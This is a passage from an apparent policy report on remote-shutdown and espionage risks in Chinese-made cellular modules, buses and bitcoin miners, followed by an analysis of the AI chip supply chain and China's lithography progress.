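This only partly answers Parton, because a meter company can decide when an update goes out without knowing what is in it. The company could test each update on a few meters first. Testing would catch an update that broke the meters immediately, but would probably miss code that did nothing until a certain date or signal.

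Quectel also said that its modules do not control the devices they are in. A meter or a tractor normally has its own processor, which controls it, while the module carries messages. A hostile module could still cut the connection or copy any data that the processor had not encrypted. To stop a tractor's engine, it would have to send a command that the tractor's processor accepted as genuine, and a well-designed tractor would reject a forged one. This defence applies less well to Quectel's "smart modules", which have powerful processors of their own and can run a whole device.

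As a safeguard for critical infrastructure, Quectel pointed to private access point names (APNs), which it said such applications "typically" use, though it gave no figures. With a private APN, the mobile operator sends a device's traffic to the owner's network instead of the open internet, and the device can reach a server, such as one in Shanghai, only if the owner allows it. But an owner can't protect a module this way without knowing it is there, and congressional investigators have found undisclosed modules in port cranes.

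Quectel had hired the security firm Finite State to audit its modules and try to break into them. Quectel's statement doesn't specify which modules or firmware versions the audits covered, whether Finite State saw all the source code, or whether it would check later updates. An audit of one version gives a buyer little assurance about the next. Parton has doubts about Finite State because of its ties to Eagle Electronics. Quectel also paid for the audits, a common limit on their independence.

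The two sides also disagree about what Quectel knows. According to *The Threat from Chinese cellular (IoT) Module Companies*, a manufacturer knows each module's location, end user, phone number and condition, because it needs them to monitor and update the module. This information would be valuable to an intelligence service even if Quectel never saw the data passing through the module. If device makers handle all updates themselves, as Quectel says, Quectel should need far less of it.

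Parton's most alarming example of spying is his claim that the British security services took apart the prime minister's car in 2022 because a module in it was sending data to China. A newspaper had reported the discovery without saying whose car it was, and Parton says a senior government source told him whose it was. The government has not published a technical report, so outsiders can't tell what data was sent or whether the module's maker was involved.

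### John Deere's stolen tractors

In 2022 Russian forces stole John Deere farm machinery in Ukraine, and the American company immobilised it remotely through the machines' cellular modules. Both sides have claimed that the case supports them. Parton argues that the modules' manufacturer could have done the same. Quectel says that normally only the equipment maker could, by shutting down its own controller.

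Quectel's argument is stronger, at least for machines with a separate controller. John Deere designed the whole tractor and could send it commands it would accept. A module supplier would have had to imitate those commands or find a flaw in the controller. The case still shows that a manufacturer can stop its machines in a war zone in another country, so it is more relevant to Chinese tractors, cranes and buses than to Chinese modules in American machines.

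A Chinese manufacturer seems to have done something similar for commercial reasons. Reuters reported in May 2025 that solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere had been disabled from China the previous November. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current used by the grid. The incident led to a dispute between the Chinese manufacturer Deye and Sol-Ark, an American supplier. Reuters could not establish how many inverters were disabled. This is the closest known case to what FDD fears, although Reuters reported no evidence that the Chinese government was involved.

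### The Norwegian bus test

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested whether a Chinese manufacturer could remotely access its buses. It compared a new electric bus from Yutong in China with a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL. Fortune (2025) reports that the testers drove both in underground mines to shut out external signals. They checked whether anyone could spy through the cameras and whether the manufacturer could affect how the bus ran.

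The cameras were not connected to the internet. But Yutong could reach each bus directly for updates and diagnostics, and a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card gave access to the controls for the battery and power supply. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that Yutong could therefore, in theory, stop a bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air.

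Ruter reported no actual shutdown. The comparison between the two buses is also weak evidence of a difference between Chinese and European buses, because the Dutch bus was an older model and newer European buses may well accept updates over the air. Ruter described the problem as one for connected buses generally, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*.

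Yutong called remote interference "technically impossible". Its reasons, according to *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, are that the update system has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking, and that it makes no update without the operator's approval. This may contradict Ruter less than it seems to, because Ruter found a path to the battery and power supply, and losing power would stop a bus even if its motor were untouched.

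Britain and Singapore also looked into their Yutong buses. Britain concluded in January 2026 that it was technically possible to disable the buses remotely, but found no evidence that anyone had done so, and kept buying them. Yutong's British dealer, Pelican, had said it controls updates in the UK and installs them only in person (routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025)). Singapore said its 20 Yutong buses could not receive updates over the air, and has since ordered 100 more electric buses from a Yutong consortium.

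In September 2026 the Danish transport company Movia published an assessment by the accounting firm EY, which found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others. But EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses. It could only report what Yutong said about its update system, which is much weaker evidence than Ruter's test. Movia had estimated in 2025 that choosing European buses over Chinese ones would cost an extra 13 million to 26 million kroner a year.

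### Can an operator disconnect a bus?

Ruter thought the Yutong bus would be easy to isolate because it had only one link to the outside world. Ruter could also hold back incoming signals and inspect an update before it reached the bus. It began putting these defences in place to protect its buses.

Arild Tjomsland, who worked on the test project, and Hanne Nettum Breivik warned in *ITS Norway mener* (Breivik and Tjomsland, 2026) against concluding that operators could simply take out the SIM card. They wrote that nobody had demonstrated this, and the testers had only suggested disconnecting the communications module. Signals can also reach a modern vehicle by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, and an electronic SIM can sit out of sight on a circuit board. They added that the manufacturer encrypts its updates, which would make it harder for an operator to see what is in them.

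A threat to stop the buses might be enough to make a country give way, as RSIS suggests, but it would also warn every operator to disconnect them. If operators could do that safely in an afternoon, the threat would be much weaker. China would be in a stronger position if the buses needed regular contact with Yutong to keep working, or if it stopped them without warning. A surprise attack might help an army, but it would leave China with nothing to bargain with unless it could offer to turn the buses back on.

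The risk from remote access grows with a supplier's market share. Of Ruter's 1,401 buses, 305 (22%) are Chinese-made, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*. Norway's road authority expects buses from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation to reach about 60% of the national fleet by 2033 unless the government acts. The ministry points out that a cyberattack on a single large supplier could then disable much of the fleet. The attackers might be criminals acting without the supplier's help. Experts found and reported flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong used, and the platform's provider fixed them.

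The ministry has proposed letting public buyers make an exception to the zero-emission rule for buses when security requires it, but it has not proposed a ban.

### Shutdown code in bitcoin miners

In 2017 Bitcoin Magazine reported that Bitmain's Antminers contained code that allowed remote shutdown. According to the magazine's later article *Bitcoin-miner Bitmain Faces Federal Investigation Over National Security Issues*, Bitmain said the feature was meant to prevent theft and later fixed the problem with a patch. The explanation is plausible, since John Deere used remote access against thieves, but the same code could also have shut down machines that nobody had stolen. There is no public evidence that Bitmain ever used it that way, and the 2017 code is a poor guide to the machines it sells today.

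In May 2024 President Biden blocked a bitcoin mining site near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. The government committee that reviews foreign investments warned that foreign mining equipment there could help with surveillance and espionage. Chinese nationals owned most of MineOne, the company that ran the site, so they would have had access to the site whoever made the machines. The order therefore isn't evidence that an Antminer is dangerous when its owner is American.

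The Department of Homeland Security investigated that question more directly in Operation Red Sunset, which Bloomberg revealed in November 2025. Inspectors examined the chips and firmware of Bitmain machines stopped at American ports to find out whether anyone could remotely manipulate the machines to spy or damage the power grid. According to The Block's *US probes Chinese bitcoin-mining machine giant Bitmain over national security concerns* (2025), officials would not tell Bloomberg what they found, and it was unclear whether the investigation was ongoing.

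Bitmain called claims that it can control machines remotely "unequivocally false" and said it knew nothing of the investigation. It said the port inspections had found "nothing out of the ordinary". American Bitcoin said its own tests found no vulnerability that would allow remote access. Both companies have an obvious interest in denying the risk, but the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote in July 2025 of "several disturbing vulnerabilities" in Bitmain's devices.

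In her March 2026 letter, Warren also asked whether mining equipment from companies controlled by a foreign adversary could present risks under the Commerce Department's technology supply-chain rules (Senate Banking Committee). By then the government had released many of the machines it had held at ports, which suggests it had found no active threat in them, or at least none it was prepared to act on.

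### What a sudden shutdown would do to the grid

American Bitcoin bought 16,000 Bitmain machines in August 2025 and planned to run 76,000 in the United States and Canada. Suppose they all used as much power as an Antminer S21 XP:

16,000 × 3,645 W ≈ 58 megawatts

76,000 × 3,645 W ≈ 277 megawatts

If the machines all stopped at once, power stations would briefly produce more electricity than customers were using, and the grid's frequency would rise. A large enough rise makes power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which can cause a blackout. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has estimated that its grid could safely lose about 2,600 megawatts of demand at once. Even if all 76,000 machines were in Texas, they would use only about a tenth of that, and an attacker would need to stop about 713,000 such machines to reach the limit.

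Grids also hold reserves to cover a sudden shortage of power, such as when a power station fails. Texas plans for a loss of about 2,750 megawatts, roughly the output of its two largest nuclear reactors. If an attacker switched the 76,000 machines back on together, the extra demand would again be about a tenth of that amount.

Control over every Bitmain machine in the United States would be far more dangerous. If all the world's miners were S21 XPs, they would draw about 14 gigawatts. The United States has 36% to 75% of mining, and Bitmain makes 82% of the machines, so its American machines would draw roughly 4 to 9 gigawatts. Texas would pass its limit if it had 63% of those machines at the low estimate, or 30% at the high one. The true load is higher because many machines are older and less efficient.

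An accident in northern Virginia in July 2024 gives some idea of the effects. A power line fault caused data centres using about 1,500 megawatts to disconnect from the grid within moments. Voltage and frequency rose, and operators had to step in, but there was no blackout. The same sudden drop in demand would be more serious in Texas, which has a much smaller grid than the one Virginia belongs to. Mining companies in Texas often shut down when electricity is expensive, but more gradually.

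An attack on this scale would require a flaw or hidden command that worked on most models, including on machines running another company's firmware. Bitmain would also lose its foreign business. China might accept that loss during a war over Taiwan, but it could hardly use the threat of an attack to win a trade dispute.

### China's suspicions of Nvidia

China has made a similar accusation against American hardware. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors (hidden ways into a device) in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export controls. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, but it published no technical evidence.

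Nvidia denied that its chips have back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building in a kill switch would be a gift to hackers. Nvidia also had a commercial motive not to build one, since customers who discovered it would have good reason to buy from someone else. The Chinese government wanted companies to buy domestic chips, so the accusation of back doors suited its policy whether or not it was true.

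American politicians had given China some grounds for suspicion. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which aims to catch smuggling by requiring advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they can be exported. In July the White House recommended exploring the idea, but Congress had not passed the bill by the end of the year. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed software that could estimate a chip's location, which data-centre operators could choose to install. In November 2026 Nvidia separately promised to make companies that rent out its chips verify their users' locations.

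Location verification can work by timing a signal. A server in a known place sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

greatest distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server's message in 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Network delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. A server in Singapore could use this limit to confirm that a chip was not in Beijing, which is more than 4,000 kilometres away. However, someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer in its place.

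None of this requires the ability to stop the chip, but a Chinese customer would still have to take Nvidia's word that the software only measures location, much as a power company has to trust Quectel. So while the proposal could make American export controls easier to enforce, it could also give Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, which Jensen Huang wants to avoid.

### How the three products compare

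| Product | Network connection | Who controls updates | How an owner can isolate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular module | Its own mobile connection, which may bypass the owner's network | The module maker writes the firmware, and the device maker usually distributes it | A private APN, or disconnecting the module and losing the remote functions |
| Bitcoin miner | The mining site's internet connection | Bitmain writes the firmware, and the owner usually decides when to install it | A firewall that allows only necessary traffic, or another company's firmware |
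| AI chip | The data centre's network, through a server | Nvidia writes the firmware and drivers, and the data centre installs them | A closed network, or a firewall that blocks contact with the maker |

Cellular modules are the most exposed of the three to remote access. They connect devices to the outside world, and they sit in large numbers of machines whose owners may have no security staff and may not know what components are inside. A mining company, by contrast, has all its machines in a few places and can monitor their traffic. Unexpected traffic is easier to spot because the machines only need to exchange small amounts of data with a mining pool, a service that combines many miners' work and shares out the rewards.

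AI chips are probably the easiest to isolate, because their owners already employ network engineers and can run training on machines without an internet connection. Other equipment in the data centre may be more vulnerable. WilmerHale warns that attackers can manipulate the control systems data centres depend on. An attacker who interfered with the cooling could force a data centre to shut down its Nvidia chips even if the chips themselves were isolated.

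### American bans on whole categories

The FCC used to put specific companies on its Covered List, but since December 2025 it has also listed whole categories of foreign-made equipment, according to Morrison Foerster. It added drones first, then home routers in March 2026, and certain power inverters and advanced robots in July. The official reasons include remote access and surveillance and, for inverters, the danger to the electricity supply.

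With a category ban, the government doesn't have to show that a particular company is dangerous, and a Chinese manufacturer can't avoid the ban by setting up a subsidiary in Germany. But the bans cover products from all foreign countries. A product generally counts as American only if it is made in the United States and more than 65% of the cost of its components is domestic. A router designed by American engineers and built in a Taiwanese factory is therefore on the list along with Chinese routers.

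The government soon made exceptions to these broad rules. Within two weeks of the drone ban, the FCC exempted models that the Defense Department had cleared, and it later exempted toys. In August the government narrowed the inverter ban to exempt some products that qualify for a manufacturing tax credit. The ban now covers inverters that work alongside the grid and have, or can accept, a part for remote communication or monitoring.

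The case for banning routers rests partly on Volt Typhoon and similar campaigns, in which hackers exploited flaws in routers. Many of the routers that Volt Typhoon took over were old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. The lack of updates helped the hackers, who did not need a manufacturer's ability to send updates. A ban could make the problem of outdated routers worse if it led households to keep old ones for longer.

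The bans also leave existing equipment in place, just as listings of single companies do. Cellular modules are not among the banned categories.

### What investigators could check

A hidden command or an unexplained connection would be strong evidence against a manufacturer. Investigators could buy modules on the open market, take others from cranes and meters, and record their traffic for several months. If a module contacted a Quectel server that its owner had never configured it to use, Quectel would find it hard to defend its claim that device makers handle all updates.

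Clean results would be less conclusive, because the next update could change the firmware. It would therefore be more useful to test whether the manufacturer can install an update without the owner's cooperation. Quectel could let independent engineers try this on an isolated test network, using its real servers and signing keys. The engineers could also build the firmware from the source code themselves and compare it with what is in the modules, to check that Quectel had shown them the right code. Parton also wants module makers to disclose where their update servers are, including backups, and whether any are in China.

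Homeland Security may already have done much of the work of examining Bitmain's miners. It could publish which models and firmware versions it examined and whether it managed to control any of them remotely, while leaving out the details an attacker would need.

Norway may provide the next useful evidence. In May 2026 its transport ministry asked the road authority to study what data buses send and receive, and whether they can run for long periods without a network connection (Samferdselsdepartementet's *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18* (2026)). The study may include physical tests, and its results are due by 1 February 2027. If the buses run normally offline for months, operators could disconnect them at the first sign of a crisis. If they start to fail after a few weeks, Yutong would have leverage over operators even if they blocked its access with a firewall.

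## How hard advanced AI chips are to replace

A country that lost its supply of advanced AI chips would have to rebuild several industries at once, whereas a meter company that lost its supply of Quectel modules could probably switch within 12 to 18 months. China has been trying to build these industries for years, and Huawei already sells working AI chips. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Chinese machines that can print the best chips in large numbers may not arrive until the late 2030s.

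Nvidia's B300, which makes up much of the company's production in 2026, is a good chip to follow through the supply chain. Two large pieces of silicon, called dies, do the calculations, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside them. The chip costs roughly $40,000.

### Design, software and design tools

Software determines how much of an Nvidia chip's computing power a customer can use. Epoch AI cites a test in which a rack of B300 chips generated 1,920 tokens (short pieces of text) per second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another.

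Nvidia's customers help it improve its chips and its software, CUDA. AI companies that push the chips to their limits find bottlenecks, and Nvidia fixes them or changes its next design. Huawei released an equivalent to CUDA, called CANN, in 2018, but it is still far less mature. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, but couldn't complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei may catch up faster in software than in manufacturing, because Chinese AI companies that can't get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to help it improve CANN.

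AI chips have billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, so engineers describe the circuits in code. Design tools, mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, turn that code into a layout and check that signals will arrive on time. A new toolmaker has to predict how a particular factory's transistors will behave, which is hard without that factory's measurements. The established companies work with TSMC while it is still developing a process. Europe and Taiwan depend on the same tools, and *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Maremonti, 2026) recommends that they work together towards an alternative.

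### Printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light

To print a circuit, a factory coats a silicon wafer with photoresist, a material that hardens or softens in light, and projects the pattern onto it. It washes away the soft parts, etches the silicon underneath and repeats the process for the next layer. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use light of 193 nanometres (nm), and the best of them, immersion machines, focus it further through a layer of water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm.

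According to Dylan, an EUV machine makes its light by hitting each tiny droplet of tin twice with a laser, heating it to about 220,000 °C. It does this 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors with hundreds of layers, each only nanometres thick. Only the German company Zeiss makes those mirrors. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in California, builds the light source around a laser from another German company, Trumpf.

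ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year and charges up to $250 million for each. It also had 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines in 2024, with Nikon holding the rest, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. ASML specializes in getting parts from many companies to work together. Maremonti puts the number of suppliers at about 800 and AI Futures Project at 5,100, probably because they count different tiers.

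Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took 23 years to develop, from the first industry consortium in 1997 to commercial production of 5 nm chips in 2020. ASML tried generating the light with xenon before it settled on tin. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to sustain the work through well over a decade without commercial production. Canon and Nikon never managed to build a commercial EUV machine. Canon has since worked on stamping patterns onto wafers instead of printing them with light, but the stamps wear out too quickly.

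Buying or stealing an ASML machine would not be enough either. ASML sends engineers to work alongside its machines, who learn some repairs, such as replacing the wiring around the tin nozzle, only through experience. ASML can also reportedly switch off its EUV machines remotely if an invader seizes them (Kumar, 2026, *Why chips have become the world’s most contested resource*).

### Fabrication and yield

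TSMC makes the B300's dies. Taiwan produces more than 90% of leading-edge chips and virtually all the advanced processors for training AI, according to Maremonti. Taiwan's lead depends on more than ASML's machines, which TSMC and Samsung both began using for commercial production in 2019. TSMC is also better at making chips with few defects.

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random, a simple formula gives the yield:

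yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip has an area of 137 square millimetres. In one example, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of these chips work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies, about the size used in large AI chips, would work. Designers can save some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part.

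Engineers raise yield by tracing defects to particular process steps, and they need a steady flow of wafers to learn from. TSMC had revenue of $122 billion in 2025, while SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had $8 billion in 2024. SMIC got some of its expertise by hiring Liang Mong Song and engineers who had worked with him at TSMC and Samsung.

TSMC guards its knowledge closely. Kumar writes that the company kept its Nanjing factory's most sensitive data on servers in Taiwan and sent it to the factory over an encrypted line, in a form that worked only once. An alarm sounded if anyone tried to carry a printout from the building.

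### Memory and packaging

HBM consists of thin memory dies stacked and connected vertically. One bad layer can ruin a stack. If each of 12 layers has a 98% chance of working, 78% of stacks will work, but if the chance is 95%, only 54% will. A newcomer therefore has to be very good at every step to make HBM cheaply.

SK Hynix used to supply almost all of Nvidia's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but in June 2026 Nvidia approved SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron to supply the latest generation, according to TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*. That gives Nvidia more choice but not necessarily more memory, because all three have essentially sold out. Some customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

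TSMC then mounts the dies and memory on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with very dense wiring, because ordinary circuit boards can't fit enough connections between the processor and its memory. TSMC calls this packaging process CoWoS, and leading AI chips depend on it. Packaging comes late in production, so a mistake can waste two good processor dies and eight stacks of memory.

### What a million B300s require

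The following calculation uses round numbers for illustration. It assumes that each processor die measures 800 square millimetres, 70% of dies are usable, 16 packages fit on a packaging wafer and 95% of finished packages work. A standard wafer has room for about 65 dies of this size, allowing for waste at its curved edge.

| Needed for one million chips | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Packages started | 1 million ÷ 0.95 | 1.05 million |
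| Processor wafers | 1.05 million × 2 ÷ (65 × 0.70) | about 46,000 |
| Memory stacks | 1.05 million × 8 | 8.4 million |
| Packaging wafers | 1.05 million ÷ 16 | about 66,000 |

If the memory makers deliver only 6 million stacks, Nvidia can start 750,000 packages and finish about 712,000 chips, and extra processor wafers would not raise that number. If the yield of processor dies fell to 35%, TSMC would need twice as many processor wafers to make the same million chips.

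Packaging limited AI chip output in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. Memory then became the main limit, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. TechSoda expects TSMC to be able to package 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, enough for a million B300s in about two weeks on the assumptions above.

Advanced processor dies were easier to get than high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or CoWoS packaging. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon bought over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging by value, but only about 12% of advanced processor dies (Epoch AI). When they needed more dies, they could outbid phone and computer companies. Outbidding them will become harder as newer AI chips move to TSMC's 3 nm process.

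A government that held back a tenth of the world's HBM would reduce the supply of AI chips almost at once, while holding back a tenth of advanced processor wafers might hurt phone makers more. But a complete cut-off at any of these stages would stop AI chip production, so a country that wants independence has to replace all of them.

### Why money is not enough

In 2023 the European Union set out to raise its share of world chip production from below 10% to 20% by 2030, with €43 billion of public and private investment. The EU's auditors concluded in 2025 that it was moving too slowly to reach that target, according to Maremonti. China's main state chip fund is looking to invest $48 billion in its latest phase. Besides expensive factories and machines, a latecomer needs suppliers who can make the parts and experienced engineers who can work out why early wafers fail.

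Profit margins also suggest that this barrier is high. HBM accounted for 63% of the cost of AI chip components in late 2025, compared with 15% for packaging and 13–14% for processor dies (Epoch AI). A B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM. At $15 per gigabyte, a deliberately low price that Epoch AI uses elsewhere, the memory costs about $4,300 and all the components about $6,900, or 17% of the chip's price. If memory costs twice as much, the components are still only about a third of the price. The rest covers Nvidia's research, other costs and profit.

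Module makers keep far less, with Quectel's margin averaging about 3%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Quectel's is probably calculated after research and salaries, but the difference is still enormous. If raising money were enough to enter the market, the profits on AI chips would attract as many competitors as modules have. Dylan thinks ASML could charge much more for its machines too.

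### SMIC without EUV machines

SMIC can't buy EUV machines because of export controls, so it prints fine patterns with DUV machines in several passes. This is like drawing every second line on a ruler and then going back to fill in the gaps. Each extra pass takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last, which raises costs and lowers yields.

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Rubin, the Nvidia generation after the B300, fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20% and TSMC's processes to stay roughly twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

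SMIC can still make a lot of chips. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called the first figure conservative and expected memory, not SMIC, to limit Huawei's production. But SMIC is slow. JP Morgan estimates that a Huawei AI chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished package, compared with about three months for similar TSMC processes (Tom's Hardware).

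China's production of advanced chips depends on foreign equipment. China imported about 180 deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to ASML machines stockpiled before restrictions took effect. SMIC's skill with these machines doesn't show that China could replace them.

Huawei hopes to get around the lack of EUV by stacking one processor die on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. China is good at packaging and can still import many of the necessary tools. But stacking lowers yield, because both dies have to work. If 70% of dies work, about half of two-die stacks will, but if only 12% of dies work, fewer than 2% of stacks will. Huawei is starting with small phone chips and doesn't plan to use the technique in its Ascend AI chips until 2030.

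### Huawei's output and its memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. The Ascend 950 can do about half as many 8-bit calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Huawei's total is therefore equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

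Huawei has to get memory wherever it can:

| Chip | Likely source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from China | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei's Ascend 910C chips provide nearly 40% of its computing power for the year, and Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile they depend on to run out in 2026. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it inferred the amounts from unusual revenue at two distributors.

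Huawei also stockpiled processor dies. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports a CSIS estimate that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies that ended up with Huawei. Each 910C chip uses two dies, and about 75% of the chips work after packaging, which gives about 750,000 chips. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, and its dies are about 400 square millimetres, compared with 665 for the 910C. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, the smaller size would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%, which is a likely reason for the change.

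Other estimates of Huawei's production are lower. Bloomberg's sources said in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch AI's estimate. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. The Council on Foreign Relations compared the companies' published plans and estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI puts the ratio at nearly seven now and 17.5 by 2027.

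Huawei's future output depends mainly on the Chinese memory maker CXMT. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 5,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028. Epoch AI estimates from those figures that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's newer chips will get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei's, so with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

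Epoch AI also modeled a very optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese companies start processing 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei would then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100 chips a year, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia might make in 2028.

Faster launches don't solve this problem. Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months but admits that supply is falling short, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026) says the chip will come out in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory. If, as Epoch AI assumes, the 950DTs of 2026 have 96 gigabytes each, the same supply of memory would make only a third as many of the new chips.

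### When a weaker chip is good enough

Whether China already has an adequate substitute depends on the buyer's purpose. A government that needs a few thousand chips for weapons research or surveillance can use Huawei's today. A company that wants to train models as large as those of its American rivals would need far more chips than Huawei can supply, and more electricity to run them.

Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips, while Huawei plans to ship a system with up to 8,192 in late 2026. Data travelling between distant parts of the system can be delayed, so performance depends heavily on the job and the software. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well the system works.

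Huawei is closer to competing with Nvidia on cost for some jobs, such as generating text. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT, half that of Nvidia's B300. At that price, the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar, but the two chips move the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate text. If Huawei can supply enough chips and its software works well, a Chinese company might therefore run a chatbot on Huawei's chips at a reasonable cost and still prefer Nvidia's for training.

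### China's own lithography machines

China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in 2026, for limited commercial use (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). The target is five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). At that rate, replacing the 180 machines China imported between 2021 and 2024 would take 36 years.

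Even China's own lithography machines may depend on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. Huawei is funding lithography suppliers and pushing SMIC to use their equipment. That could matter more than another prototype, because Chinese chipmakers have long avoided domestic lithography machines.

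China is further behind in EUV. TrendForce (2025) summarises a Reuters report that former ASML engineers, working under false names, had built a prototype EUV machine by reverse-engineering ASML's. China had offered such recruits signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The prototype contains parts from older ASML machines and produces EUV light, but it had made no working chips by August 2026. The target is 2028, though James considers 2030 more realistic. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October that China was developing EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026).

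The Shanghai startup Langdao Silex has also shown a prototype EUV light source that produces 15 watts and has 90% domestic components, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The company promises a commercial version in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that the light source performs far below what chipmakers need, and that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless.

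### Forecasts for Chinese lithography

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used ASML's history to make two estimates of when Chinese EUV machines would reach large-scale commercial production. The whole industry took 23 years to develop EUV, so if China started in earnest between 2015 and 2021 and took as long, it would finish between 2038 and 2044. The second estimate starts from China's best machine, a 2025 EUV prototype that resembles those ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. Commercial 5 nm production followed 12 to 14 years after those shipments, and the same gap would put Chinese production between 2037 and 2039.

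The same methods give a range of 2032 to 2038 for immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips. The group had expected a Chinese machine comparable to a 2009 ASML machine to enter mass production in 2027 at the earliest. If the machines that went into production in 2026 are that good, the second method's range becomes a year earlier, 2032 to 2035.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
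| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 7 nm production with Chinese DUV machines | Mid-2030s |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 5 nm production with Chinese EUV machines | Late 2030s |
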